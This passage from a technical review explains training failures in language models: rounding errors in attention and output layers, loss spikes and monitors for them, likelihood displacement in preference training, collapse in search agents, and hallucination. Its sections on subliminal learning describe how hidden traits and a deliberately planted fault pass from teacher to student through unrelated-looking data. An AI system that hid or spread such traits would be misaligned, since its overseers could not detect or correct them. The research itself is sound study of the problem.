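The repair did not carry over to a newer model. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, tested Qiu and Yao's released code on a model with 450 million parameters. The modified model fell behind the unmodified version after about 2.5 billion tokens, then stalled, and they stopped the run at 13.2 billion. The new constant caused this failure, which was worse than the one the repair was meant to prevent. The constant makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but if the tied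 maximum is 100, the code subtracts 200, and every exponential is at most e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Even FP32 cannot store numbers that small accurately. Ties are also common among large scores, because above 128, BF16 can store only whole numbers.

### A second error behind the first

Chen, Dong and colleagues trained a model with FlashAttention-3, a newer version of the method, and it trained normally for 25 billion tokens. Its gradient then grew a thousandfold, and the loss ended 0.2 above that of an otherwise identical run with FP32 attention. To find the source, they froze the model partway through the failure and recalculated the gradients of two attention layers in FP32, without changing any of the model's outputs. The median size of the whole gradient dropped from 5,354 to 18, so almost all of it had been rounding error.

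Much of the error again came through δ, but from a different rounding step in softmax. The error formula, −αe k̄, matched the measured error almost perfectly. Correcting that step stopped the gradient from exploding, but in the worst layers the median error in the query gradient was still 219% of the gradient. An engineer watching only the loss curve would probably have considered the problem solved.

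The remaining error arose because FlashAttention-3 rounds the score gradients to BF16 before multiplying them by the keys. Before rounding, the score gradients pⱼ(aⱼ − δ) add up to zero, because the weights pⱼ add up to 1 and δ is the weighted average of the aⱼ. Adding the same vector to every key therefore leaves the query's gradient unchanged. The rounded score gradients may not add up to zero, so a vector shared by all the keys can change the query's gradient.

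In a four-key example from the paper, rounding to BF16 changes the first entry of the query's gradient from 0 to −24. The score gradients are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0, and all four keys have 65,536 as their first entry. Because the score gradients sum to zero, the first entry of the query's gradient should also be zero. But BF16 rounds 1 + 3/1024 to 1, so the sum becomes −3/1024. Multiplying by 65,536 and by a scale factor of 1/8 gives −24.

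The repair, called GProj, subtracts a small multiple of the attention weights from the rounded score gradients so that the gradients add up to zero again. It cut the median error in the query gradient from 219% to 0.34%. The model then reached the same final loss as the one with FP32 attention. Each training step took 4.7% longer, compared with 33% longer for an optimised FP32 version.

This is a clearer theory-led case than Qiu and Yao's, because the identity predicted an error that no correction to the model's outputs could remove, and the repair restores that identity. However, the evidence is narrow, since the training comparison used one model size and one random seed, with query-key normalisation, a common stabiliser, switched off.

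The same frozen-model test can also rule out rounding in attention as the cause. Chen, Dong and colleagues trained three ordinary transformers with 102 million parameters at four times their normal learning rate, and all three became unstable. At the worst moment of one run, the gradient's size was 4,914 with BF16 attention gradients and 4,989 with FP32 ones, a difference too small for rounding in attention to have been responsible.

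### Late divergence in the output layer

In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) studied failures that come very late in training. They trained two models with 404 million parameters whose loss curves were nearly identical for most of the run. Then the model with the higher learning rate stopped improving, and its loss rose steadily without recovering. The researchers call such failures time bombs. They are especially wasteful because most of the computing budget is gone by the time anyone notices.

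The output layer multiplies the final hidden embedding h by a matrix with one row per token in the vocabulary, giving one logit per token. The gradient for row i is (pᵢ − yᵢ)h, where pᵢ is the predicted probability of token i and yᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. The pᵢ sum to 1, as do the yᵢ, so the gradients of all the rows sum to zero. The two-class network in the introduction had gradients of +0.73 and −0.73 for the same reason. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the average row unchanged.

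Adam can shift the average of the rows even when their gradients sum to zero. It divides each gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size, which differs greatly between common and rare tokens. Suppose three rows have gradients of 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7 for some entry. Plain gradient descent changes them by amounts that sum to zero, so their average stays the same. Adam changes them by roughly −η, −η and +η, where η is the learning rate, so their average falls by about η/3. Felix Stollenwerk and Tobias Stollenwerk described this drift in 2025. Over a long run, it can push the average logit far from zero.

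In exact arithmetic, the drift would be harmless. Adding one vector to every row shifts all logits by the same amount, and softmax depends only on their differences. The gradient sent back to the rest of the network is also unaffected, again because the pᵢ − yᵢ sum to zero. An engineer who relied on this analysis alone would have wrongly ruled out the drift as a cause.

Rounding can change the probabilities when all the logits drift by the same amount. Logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. If both drift down by 1,025, to −1,025 and −1,024, the probabilities should stay the same. But BF16 numbers near that size are 8 apart, so both logits round to −1,024 and the probabilities become 0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting the largest logit afterwards does not help, because rounding has already removed the difference.

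If rounding is the cause, more precise arithmetic should prevent the failure even while the logits drift. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues tested this on models with 28 million parameters, trained on about 28 times the amount of text that makes the best use of the computing budget. They changed the precision only in the output layer. The table shows how many of five runs diverged at each peak learning rate, with a dash where there is no result.

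| Output layer | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| BF16, weights stored in FP32 | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| BF16, weights stored in BF16 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The logits also grew in the FP32 runs, but those runs did not fail. This is strong evidence that drift is dangerous only when combined with rounding.

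They propose training the output layer with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step but does not rescale individual gradients. The rest of the model keeps AdamW, the version of Adam they used. The output gradients then still sum to zero, so the average row no longer drifts. In 404-million-parameter models, training with this repair was stable at the highest learning rate they tried, where every AdamW variant diverged. The repair needed a high momentum of 0.99, probably because the steps for rare tokens are otherwise too small. When the output layer was stored entirely in BF16, the repair prevented divergence but led to a noticeably higher loss than other remedies.

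It is uncertain how far these results apply to large runs. The precision tests cover only the smallest models. At the largest size, 1.4 billion parameters, each method was run only once, and those runs concern sudden spikes instead of late divergence. The experiments also used high learning rates to provoke the failure. The lowest rate at which the standard mixed setting diverged, 0.03, is nearly 40 times the highest rate used to train the K2 models, although small models generally tolerate higher rates.

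A rounding error in the calculation of the loss, found earlier by Jonathan Barron and colleagues (2026), may contribute to the failure along with rounding of the logits. When Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues corrected the error in the loss, none of their standard mixed-precision runs diverged within the 16 billion tokens of training, even though the rounding error in the logits kept growing. When the output layer was stored entirely in BF16, the correction only delayed the failure. The two errors seem to act together, at least in the mixed-precision setting.

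### Remedies adopted before their explanations

Engineers had working remedies for growing logits long before anyone connected that growth with rounding. Google researchers introduced z-loss while training PaLM, a large language model. It adds a penalty of 0.0001 × (log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The penalty is about 0.0002 for logits of 0 and 1 and about 105 for logits of −1,025 and −1,024, even though the ordinary loss is the same for both pairs. The penalty therefore pulls the logits towards zero. The Marin community, which builds open models, still included z-loss in its training recipe in 2026 and found that results became substantially worse without it.

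Another remedy, μ-centring, subtracts the average row from the output matrix after every step. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues compared z-loss, μ-centring and their own optimiser change, and found that all three kept the rounding error in the logits low and prevented late divergence in five runs each. They conclude that the remedies work through the same numerical mechanism. The comparison alone could not establish that, because all three also keep the logits small, and smaller logits have smaller rounding errors whether or not those errors cause the divergence. The FP32 runs are stronger evidence because they separate the effect of rounding error from that of logit size. Given that evidence, z-loss counts as a fix that was explained later, at least for this kind of failure.

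Query-key normalisation limits attention scores by rescaling queries and keys to a fixed size before taking their dot product. If each query and key has 64 entries with an average square of 1, each has length 8, so no score can exceed 8 × 8/√64 = 8. Qiu and Yao suggest, but did not test, that the method also makes the rank-one errors less alike, so that the errors no longer accumulate. All of the late divergences in the output layer happened in models that used query-key normalisation, so it does not prevent them.

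Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 in 2025 using QK-clip, a method that scales down the query and key weights to keep attention scores from growing too large. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, cite Moonshot's report that the model trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. But it is hard to say how much QK-clip contributed without a matching run that lacked it.

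The work on FlashAttention-3 offers a partial explanation of why scores grow. When Chen, Dong and colleagues left the gradient error uncorrected, typical scores in one layer reached about 49,000, compared with about 7 when the gradients were accurate. Clipping would limit the damage in a run with that error but would not correct the error itself. According to the same paper, Moonshot's later model, Kimi K3, keeps the attention output in FP32 during training. This removes the error that Qiu and Yao found, but not the one in the score gradients.

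The crudest remedies are to skip the data that came before a loss spike or to restart from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Both assume that bad data or chance caused the spike. The PaLM team had already found that the same batches did not cause spikes when replayed from a different checkpoint. When Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues skipped high-loss batches and restored the optimiser's earlier state, new spikes soon followed. Leaving out the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes but made the model learn less well.

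One example shows how fragile a model is during a spike. The input was a sentence that no sensible data filter would have removed. It ended in "Command", and the correct next token was "ery", completing "Commandery". The model gave a logit of 782 to the unrelated token "ible", and its loss was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma while keeping the same target reduced the loss to 12.7.

Normalisation layers often multiply each value by a trainable factor, but some models omit these factors. Restoring them, a simple architectural change, mostly eliminated these sudden spikes and made all five test runs smooth. This remedy was found by trial and error and still lacks a full explanation.

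### Spikes in a large run

The K2 team's records show that spikes are still common. *K2-Horizon* counts a spike when the loss rises more than five times its usual fluctuation above its recent median. The path that led to the finished 375-billion-parameter model had 154 spikes in 450,000 steps. The team found another 222 in training that it discarded after returning to an earlier checkpoint. Forty rollbacks exceeded the usual 250 steps between checkpoints, and the longest discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens.

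Size alone does not explain the differences between the models. The 7-billion-parameter model needed 43 rollbacks, the 32-billion model needed 13, and the 3.7-billion model needed one, despite 225 spikes. In the 0.9-billion model, 91% of the spikes came in the first 40% of training, compared with 43% to 67% in the other runs. It was the only model whose learning rate fell during pretraining. The team suspects that holding the rate constant allowed late spikes in the others, but did not run a controlled test.

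A small calculation also influenced the design of four of the models. Standard normalisation scales a vector so that its squared entries average 1. In a vector with d entries, a single entry can therefore be as large as √d if all the others are near zero. For the 32-billion model, with 5,120 entries, the limit is about 72. Normalising four groups of entries separately lowers it to about 36. The team reports that this substantially improved stability. But the 7-billion model also used four groups and was among the less stable runs, so limiting these values is not enough to ensure stability.

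Failures are hard to detect early. Engineers often watch the size of the gradient, but on the largest K2 model it gave almost no warning of a spike. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the gradient size over the previous ten steps nearly doubled the odds of a spike, but increases 11 to 100 steps beforehand did not measurably help predict one. The team notes that the rise in the last few steps may already be part of the spike.

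The team therefore relied on an automatic check that restarted the run from a checkpoint when ten consecutive losses were too high. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. After restarts from step 199,500, five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again at almost the same place. The run got past that point only after an engineer rolled it back to step 196,000. About a thousand steps later, the software resumed from a single checkpoint more than forty times until another, deeper rollback solved the problem. Restarting eventually worked, but it did not identify a cause, and nobody could tell in advance how far back to go.

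### Monitors based on a known cause

A diagnosis can indicate what to measure instead of the loss. Huang and colleagues built on Qiu and Yao's finding that rounding errors in flash attention add up in a few fixed directions. They showed that over n samples the consistent part of the error grows in proportion to n, while the random part grows only like √n. A few directions should therefore come to dominate the change in the weights over a few hundred steps, long before the failure shows in the loss.

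One measure of this is the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values of 5, 5, 5 and 5 has a stable rank of 4, and one with 10, 1, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.03. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters and deliberately damaged the numbers that flash attention uses to compute its gradients. In the run with the worst damage, the loss began to rise around step 19,000. At step 15,000 the loss and the gradient size were still falling, but the stable rank of the weight changes over the previous 500 steps was only 51% of that in a healthy run. The stable rank of the weights was 96% of normal, because the changes over 500 steps are small compared with the weights themselves.

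For milder damage, the product of the query and key weight matrices gave a clearer signal than the separate matrices. Attention scores depend on the two matrices only through this product, so any weight change that affects the scores must also change the product. Shortly before the loss rose in a second damaged run, a related measure of spread was 17% below normal for the separate matrices and 26% below for the product.

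Huang and colleagues built a separate monitor for the routers in mixture-of-experts models, which measures how evenly a router spreads its probabilities over the experts for each token. Some developers instead check whether the router's weight vectors for different experts are becoming too similar. But adding the same vector to all of them makes them more similar without changing any routing decision, because softmax ignores the common shift. When Huang and colleagues damaged attention, the router measure changed by less than 0.6% at step 15,000, while the attention monitor fell by about 13%. An engineer who saw that pattern would know to look at attention first.

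These monitors have not yet caught a fault that arose naturally. The damaged runs kept at most two binary digits after the leading one, whereas BF16 keeps seven, so real rounding errors would be much smaller. The warning also required comparison with a healthy run of the same model, because healthy weight changes can be concentrated in a few directions too. A developer who can afford only one full run would have to get that baseline from a smaller model or from theory.

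## Can theory explain why further training makes a model behave worse?

When developers train a model further after pretraining, to make it safer or to copy another model's abilities, the model can get worse even if the arithmetic is accurate and the loss falls. For example, training that favours an answer can make that answer less likely, or a model can acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait.

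### Training on preferences

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which is better. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a reward model to these labels. This method assumes that a rater picks answer y⁺ over y⁻ with probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are their rewards and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) (*ACPO*, 2026). A reward gap of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high rewards without moving too far from its starting point.

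In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model, which they called direct preference optimisation (DPO). They showed that the log-ratio between the new model's probability for an answer and the old model's can stand in for the reward. The loss for a pair is then

loss = −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from the start, and β is a constant.

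The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If the preferred answer's probability drops from 0.4 to 0.04 while the other's drops from 0.2 to 0.001, the ratio rises from 2 to 40. The loss falls even though the preferred answer is a tenth as likely as before. In 2024 several groups reported that preferred answers do lose probability during DPO.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause of likelihood displacement, their name for the preferred answer losing probability during DPO. Others had blamed limited model capacity, interference between many examples or tokens, or the supervised training that usually comes before DPO. To test these explanations, they trained three models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on a single prompt at a time, with one-token answers. The preferred answer still lost probability in every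 run, and it also did so when they left out the supervised stage.

Sometimes the probability lost by the preferred answer moved to harmless alternatives. Training Llama-3-8B to favour "Yes" over "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts, but other spellings of "yes" were among the answers that gained the most. In OLMo-1B, training the model to favour "No" over "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01, while the probability of "Yes", the opposite answer, rose sharply.

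The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues generated two answers to each unsafe prompt and trained each model to favour refusals. The refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. Because both models already refused most of the time, over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals, which were similar to each other in the way "No" and "Never" are.

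### Why the preferred answer loses probability

A short calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose each answer is one token, and hold the output vectors (the rows of the output layer's matrix) fixed. Token z has the logit w_z·h, where w_z is its output vector and h is the hidden embedding. The softmax sum is the same for both answers, so it cancels in the gap:

log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻) = (w₊ − w₋)·h.

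The gradient of this gap with respect to h is w₊ − w₋, the preferred output vector minus the dispreferred one, so a training step moves h in that direction. The logit of every token z, including tokens that appear in neither answer, then changes in proportion to w_z·(w₊ − w₋).

Suppose the output vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (2, 1) for "Yes". When the hidden state h is (0, 1), all three logits are 1, so each token has a probability of one third. Training the model to make "No" more likely relative to "Never" moves h in the direction (−1, 1) − (−2, 1) = (1, 0). A step of size 1 changes the logits by −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes", and the probabilities become 4.7%, 1.7% and 93.6%. "No" is now more likely than "Never", as intended, but it is less likely than before the step because most of the probability has moved to "Yes".

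The subtraction cancels the part that "No" and "Never" have in common, and what remains points towards "Yes". If the output vectors are fixed, the preferred token's logit falls whenever w₊·w₋ is larger than the squared length of w₊. Here w₊·w₋ is 3 and the squared length of w₊ is 2, so the logit falls.

The same effect is harmless when training favours "No" over "Yes". The direction is now (−3, 0), and the same step size gives "Never" a probability of 95% and "No" 4.7%. The model still disagrees with the statement but uses a different word.

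In real training the output vectors also move. Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-token answers, the preferred answer's probability falls faster when the two output vectors are more closely aligned, and when the output vectors of other likely tokens align with w₊ − w₋. Alignment with w₊ − w₋ also predicts which tokens gain probability.

### Finding the harmful pairs

For longer answers, the hidden embeddings also matter. To make a token in the rejected answer less likely, training subtracts a multiple of the current hidden embedding h⁻ from that token's output vector. At a position in the preferred answer with embedding h⁺, this lowers the same token's logit by an amount proportional to h⁺·h⁻. If the embeddings are similar, making the rejected answer less likely also makes the preferred answer less likely.

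Razin and colleagues turned this into the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let S⁺ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the preferred answer and S⁻ the sum over the dispreferred one. Then

CHES = S⁺·S⁻ − |S⁺|².

If S⁺ = (2, 1), the score is 7 − 5 = 2 for a similar S⁻ of (3, 1) and 0 − 5 = −5 for an unrelated S⁻ of (−1, 2). A higher score predicts more displacement.

The formula depends on two simplifications. First, the derivation treats every hidden embedding as a parameter that training can change independently, whereas a real network computes them all from the same weights. Second, the exact expression gives each pair of positions its own coefficient, but Razin and colleagues found that these were mostly positive in real models and set them all to 1. The theory also covers only the change at one instant, so it left open whether the score would predict anything over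 a whole training run.

They tested the score by ranking the pairs in a standard preference dataset and training on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The subsets' order by score exactly matched their order by how much probability the preferred answers lost. In subsets with low scores, the preferred answers became more likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits separating the answers and the similarity of their last embeddings, did not predict displacement. Computing the score takes one pass through the data before training, which is much less computation than influence functions need to trace a behaviour back to training examples.

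The raw CHES score tends to be high when the rejected answer is long, so Razin and colleagues filtered with a version that corrects for length. Keeping only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop in refusals. An existing remedy, which adds a supervised term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred answer, also prevented the drop, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. The supervised term counts as a fix that was explained later, because engineers had proposed it before Razin and colleagues analysed why it helps. Filtering by CHES score is theory-led, because the score came from the derivation and its prediction could have failed.

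However, the filter discards most of the pairs. Keeping up to 15% of them worked about as well, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score highest, so a developer who already has those labels might get much of the benefit by dropping such pairs without computing scores. Razin and colleagues did not test whether filtering helps in general instruction-following, where they suspect displacement is often harmless.

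### Rival accounts and changed objectives

Later explanations differ mostly in emphasis. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) agrees that similarity between the two answers can make the preferred one less likely, but treats their initial probabilities as equally important. In one of the paper's examples, the preferred answer's probability rises slowly before declining, a pattern that a theory describing a single moment of training could easily miss.

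In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one gradient step on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, as intended, and hardly affected unrelated answers. It also made paraphrases of the preferred answer more likely, an effect the paper calls semantic spillover. The paper suggests that this may contribute to displacement, presumably because the paraphrases take probability from the preferred answer. That would explain harmless displacement better than the jump from "No" to "Yes".

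Other researchers change the objective and keep all the data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) starts from DPO's tendency to drive both answers' probabilities to zero. DPO uses a particular measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point, and the paper identifies which other measures keep training tractable and stable. *ACPO* treats the two answers asymmetrically in models that handle both images and text.

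*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) argues against filtering out similar pairs because they may contain useful information, even if a loss that depends only on the gap handles them badly. Its method looks for small perturbations of the model that make the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. Two years after the first reports of displacement, the paper still describes it as a critical issue for DPO-style methods.

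### The same mechanism in search agents

Displacement also occurs in reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) generates several answers to a question, scores each one, and computes its advantage by subtracting the group's mean score and dividing by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the correct ones get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. Training makes every token in an answer more or less likely according to that answer's single advantage.

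In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied models trained with this method to use a search engine. These runs often collapse. In one run, the probability of correct answers stagnated, then declined from about step 60 to step 120. The reward was still rising during those steps, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline. After that, the probability dropped sharply and the gradient exploded.

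According to one theorem, wrong answers lower the probability of correct ones during training when the model gives the wrong answers low probability and their hidden embeddings resemble those of the correct answers. Both conditions are more common when the model uses search. An agent may issue a good query and still answer wrongly, and GRPO then penalises the query along with the rest of the response. By training step 140, about 60% of wrong answers began with a search that retrieved the same documents as the search in a correct answer. Text returned by the search engine also differs from what the model would write, which lowers the probability of whatever the model writes next.

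The repair adds a penalty when an action, such as a query, becomes less likely overall. If the log-probabilities of a query's three tokens change by +0.1, −0.3 and −0.1, the total change is −0.3 and the penalty is the sum of the two falls, 0.4. If the first token instead gains 0.5, the total is positive and there is no penalty. The penalty applies to answers with an advantage of zero or more.

Deng and colleagues tested the penalty on four Qwen2.5 models, two with 3 billion parameters and two with 7 billion. Ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps on all four, and the penalty prevented this each time. On the 7-billion-parameter base model, accuracy averaged 48.0% over seven question-answering benchmarks with the penalty, compared with 35.0% for the best published checkpoint from before a collapse. At a twentieth of its usual weight, the penalty only delayed the collapse in one model, from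 about step 200 to step 220.

Others have attributed these collapses to small differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them, or to improbable wrong answers. Deng and colleagues object that neither account explains why PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, is comparatively stable on the same task. Their own experiment is also inconclusive, because a penalty on falling probabilities limits how far the model can move in a step, which might suppress a collapse that had another cause. The repair is theory-led in a loose sense, since it follows from the diagnosis that correct answers were losing probability, but anyone who had plotted that probability could have designed it without the theorem about embeddings.

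### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often use distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. In July 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up traits that do not appear in the data, an effect they named subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation, tells the teacher that it loves cats. The teacher then continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a filter removes any output containing more than numbers and separators. The student starts as the same model without the prompt and trains on the remaining lists. It then answers "cat" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect with OpenAI's GPT-4o and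 GPT-4.1 models and with the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

They also proved a theorem about why this can happen. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and a small gradient step changes the teacher's weights by Δ. Let J be the table of how fast each output changes with each weight, for whatever inputs the student will train on. On those inputs the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The dot product of this movement with the teacher's own is

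Δ·(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which cannot be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, even if the inputs are meaningless. If the teacher's step lowered some loss, such as a measure of how little it likes cats, the student's step will tend to lower that loss too.

Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with Δ = (0.2, −0.1) and J = (3, 1). The output changes by 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student moves by 0.1 × 0.5 × (3, 1) = (0.15, 0.05). The second weight moves the wrong way, but the dot product of the student's movement with Δ is 0.03 − 0.005 = 0.025, so the overall movement is still towards the teacher.

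The argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. If they don't, their outputs differ mostly because of their different starting weights, and the argument no longer relates the student's step to Δ. Experiments support this. Cloud and colleagues passed a trait between models with the same base, but their attempts with different base models mostly failed, as *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) likewise found a shared start strictly necessary in small image classifiers.

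The remedy is to distil from a teacher built on a different base model from the student's. Filtering out mentions of the trait cannot be enough, since the number lists had already passed such a filter. Changing the base model can make distillation less effective, however, because distillation often works better when the student starts from the teacher's own weights. The theorem implies this remedy, but it appeared in the same paper as the experiments, so it is hard to tell whether anyone used the theorem to find it.

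### From one step to a whole run

The theorem's guarantee covers only the first training step, but real distillation takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests what happens after that step in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs. The teacher trained on digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained on images of random noise to match only the teacher's three spare outputs.

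Although the student never trained on digits, it classified 55% of them correctly on average over 100 runs, compared with 10% for guessing. On 78% of steps, the gradient for matching the teacher pointed slightly in the same direction as the gradient for classifying digits. The average cosine between them was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, but the small effects added up.

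To check that this alignment caused the effect, Kitkana and Arora removed it. Whenever the two gradients were aligned, the researchers subtracted the part of the student's gradient that lay along the digit gradient. Accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the theorem's mechanism operates throughout training, at least in a network this small. Removing the alignment is less useful as a repair, because researchers must know which trait to look for before they can compute the gradient to remove.

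Another remedy, liminal training, keeps the student's outputs close to their original values early in training and gradually relaxes the constraint. Others had found that it worked in small language models, but here it only delayed the transfer, and the student still reached 49%.

Li and colleagues derived more detailed predictions for the same kind of experiment. In a one-step version, the change in the student's digit logits is the correction the teacher would make, multiplied by a matrix of the form MMᵀ, which can shrink or turn a vector but never reverse it. The number of spare outputs limits the rank of this matrix, so having too few should weaken the transfer. Random noise should work better than real images because it excites the network's internal features more evenly. Their experiments supported both predictions, though the advantage of noise was already known, so the theory explained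 that result after the fact.

Starting from the same weights does not guarantee that a student will pick up its teacher's fault. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) gave a teacher a hidden fault by swapping the labels for trousers and sandals in a set of clothing images. The student trained only to match the teacher's outputs on handwritten digits. A convolutional network passed on practically none of the fault, a very narrow network with ordinary layers passed on about 41% of it, and a simulated quantum network passed on 95%. Zhang and Chen also calculated how much of the relevant weight change shows in the public outputs, and ranking the three networks by this measure gave the correct order. In the experiments with spare outputs, moving the teacher too far from its starting weights made transfer worse, as expected once JΔ is no longer a good approximation.

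### Does the theorem explain language models?

The theorem fits the language-model experiments less well. In most of them, the teacher gets its trait from a prompt, so its weights are unchanged and Δ is zero. The theorem also concerns plain gradient descent on all the weights, a setting in which later researchers have had trouble finding the effect.

Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, a method that freezes each weight matrix and learns a low-rank correction to it. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 trainable values instead of a million. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when all the weights were trained. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named the wolf in 50% of answers with that prompt and 13% without it, compared with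 a 9% baseline. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fragile artefact of LoRA. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether this conclusion also applies to the strongest results of Cloud and colleagues.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank, Bhatia and colleagues also found no transfer with full training in three models, but they regard low rank as a condition of the mechanism. They propose that the teacher's prompt acts much like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal values, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. Removing the learned vector from a student eliminated over half of the trait. Adding a fixed vector has the same effect as changing a constant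 in one layer, so on this account prompted teachers may be closer to the case the theorem covers after all.

The steering account predicts that a trait will transfer only if adding its vector directly to the original model produces the trait. Across 16 animals, the vector's effect and the transfer were well correlated, and there was no transfer for the four animals whose vectors had no effect. The account also suggests that traits do not transfer between different base models because a vector for "cats" affects number lists in ways specific to one model. Vectors taken from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's number lists.

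The optimiser's role is harder to explain. Blank and colleagues observed the effect with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, even when both reached a similar loss. They found that a few LoRA weights have very large gradients that overwhelm the weak trait signal unless the optimiser scales them down. Another group reported transfer with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, a result that Blank and colleagues could not reproduce. The theorem allows all of these results because it guarantees that the student will not move away from the teacher but puts little constraint on how far the student will move towards it.

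Subliminal learning is fragile, which suggests simpler remedies than a new base model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites evidence that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroys the signal. The paraphrases should presumably come from a model without the trait, because Blank and colleagues found that a biased teacher can also transmit its trait through paraphrases. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also describes the effect as brittle, but lists other ways to transmit hidden traits, such as a biased selection of otherwise ordinary data.

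*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* found that once a trait reached the first student in a chain, it faded only slowly as each student became the next teacher. The paper also cites work in which ordinary prose carried a trait between different architectures. Prose can express a trait in ways that any model could learn from, so using a different base model would not prevent transfer in that case.

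## Can statistics explain why a trained model gives wrong answers?

A model can train without any of the failures described so far and still give wrong answers. A chatbot may invent a date of birth, an image classifier may recognise waterbirds only against water, and a change too small to see may make a classifier mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. Each of these errors has a statistical explanation, but only some explanations have led to repairs.

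### Confident falsehoods

Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if every sentence in the training text were true.

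The argument connects generating valid statements with classifying statements as valid or invalid. A language model gives every string a probability, so it can also be used as a classifier that labels strings above some threshold valid and the rest invalid. A model that often misclassifies statements this way must also generate invalid ones.

Let V be the set of valid strings and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| members. The judge's test consists half of training text and half of errors drawn at random from E, and its threshold is 1/|E|. Then

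error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ,

where the error rate is the share of the model's own output that is false.

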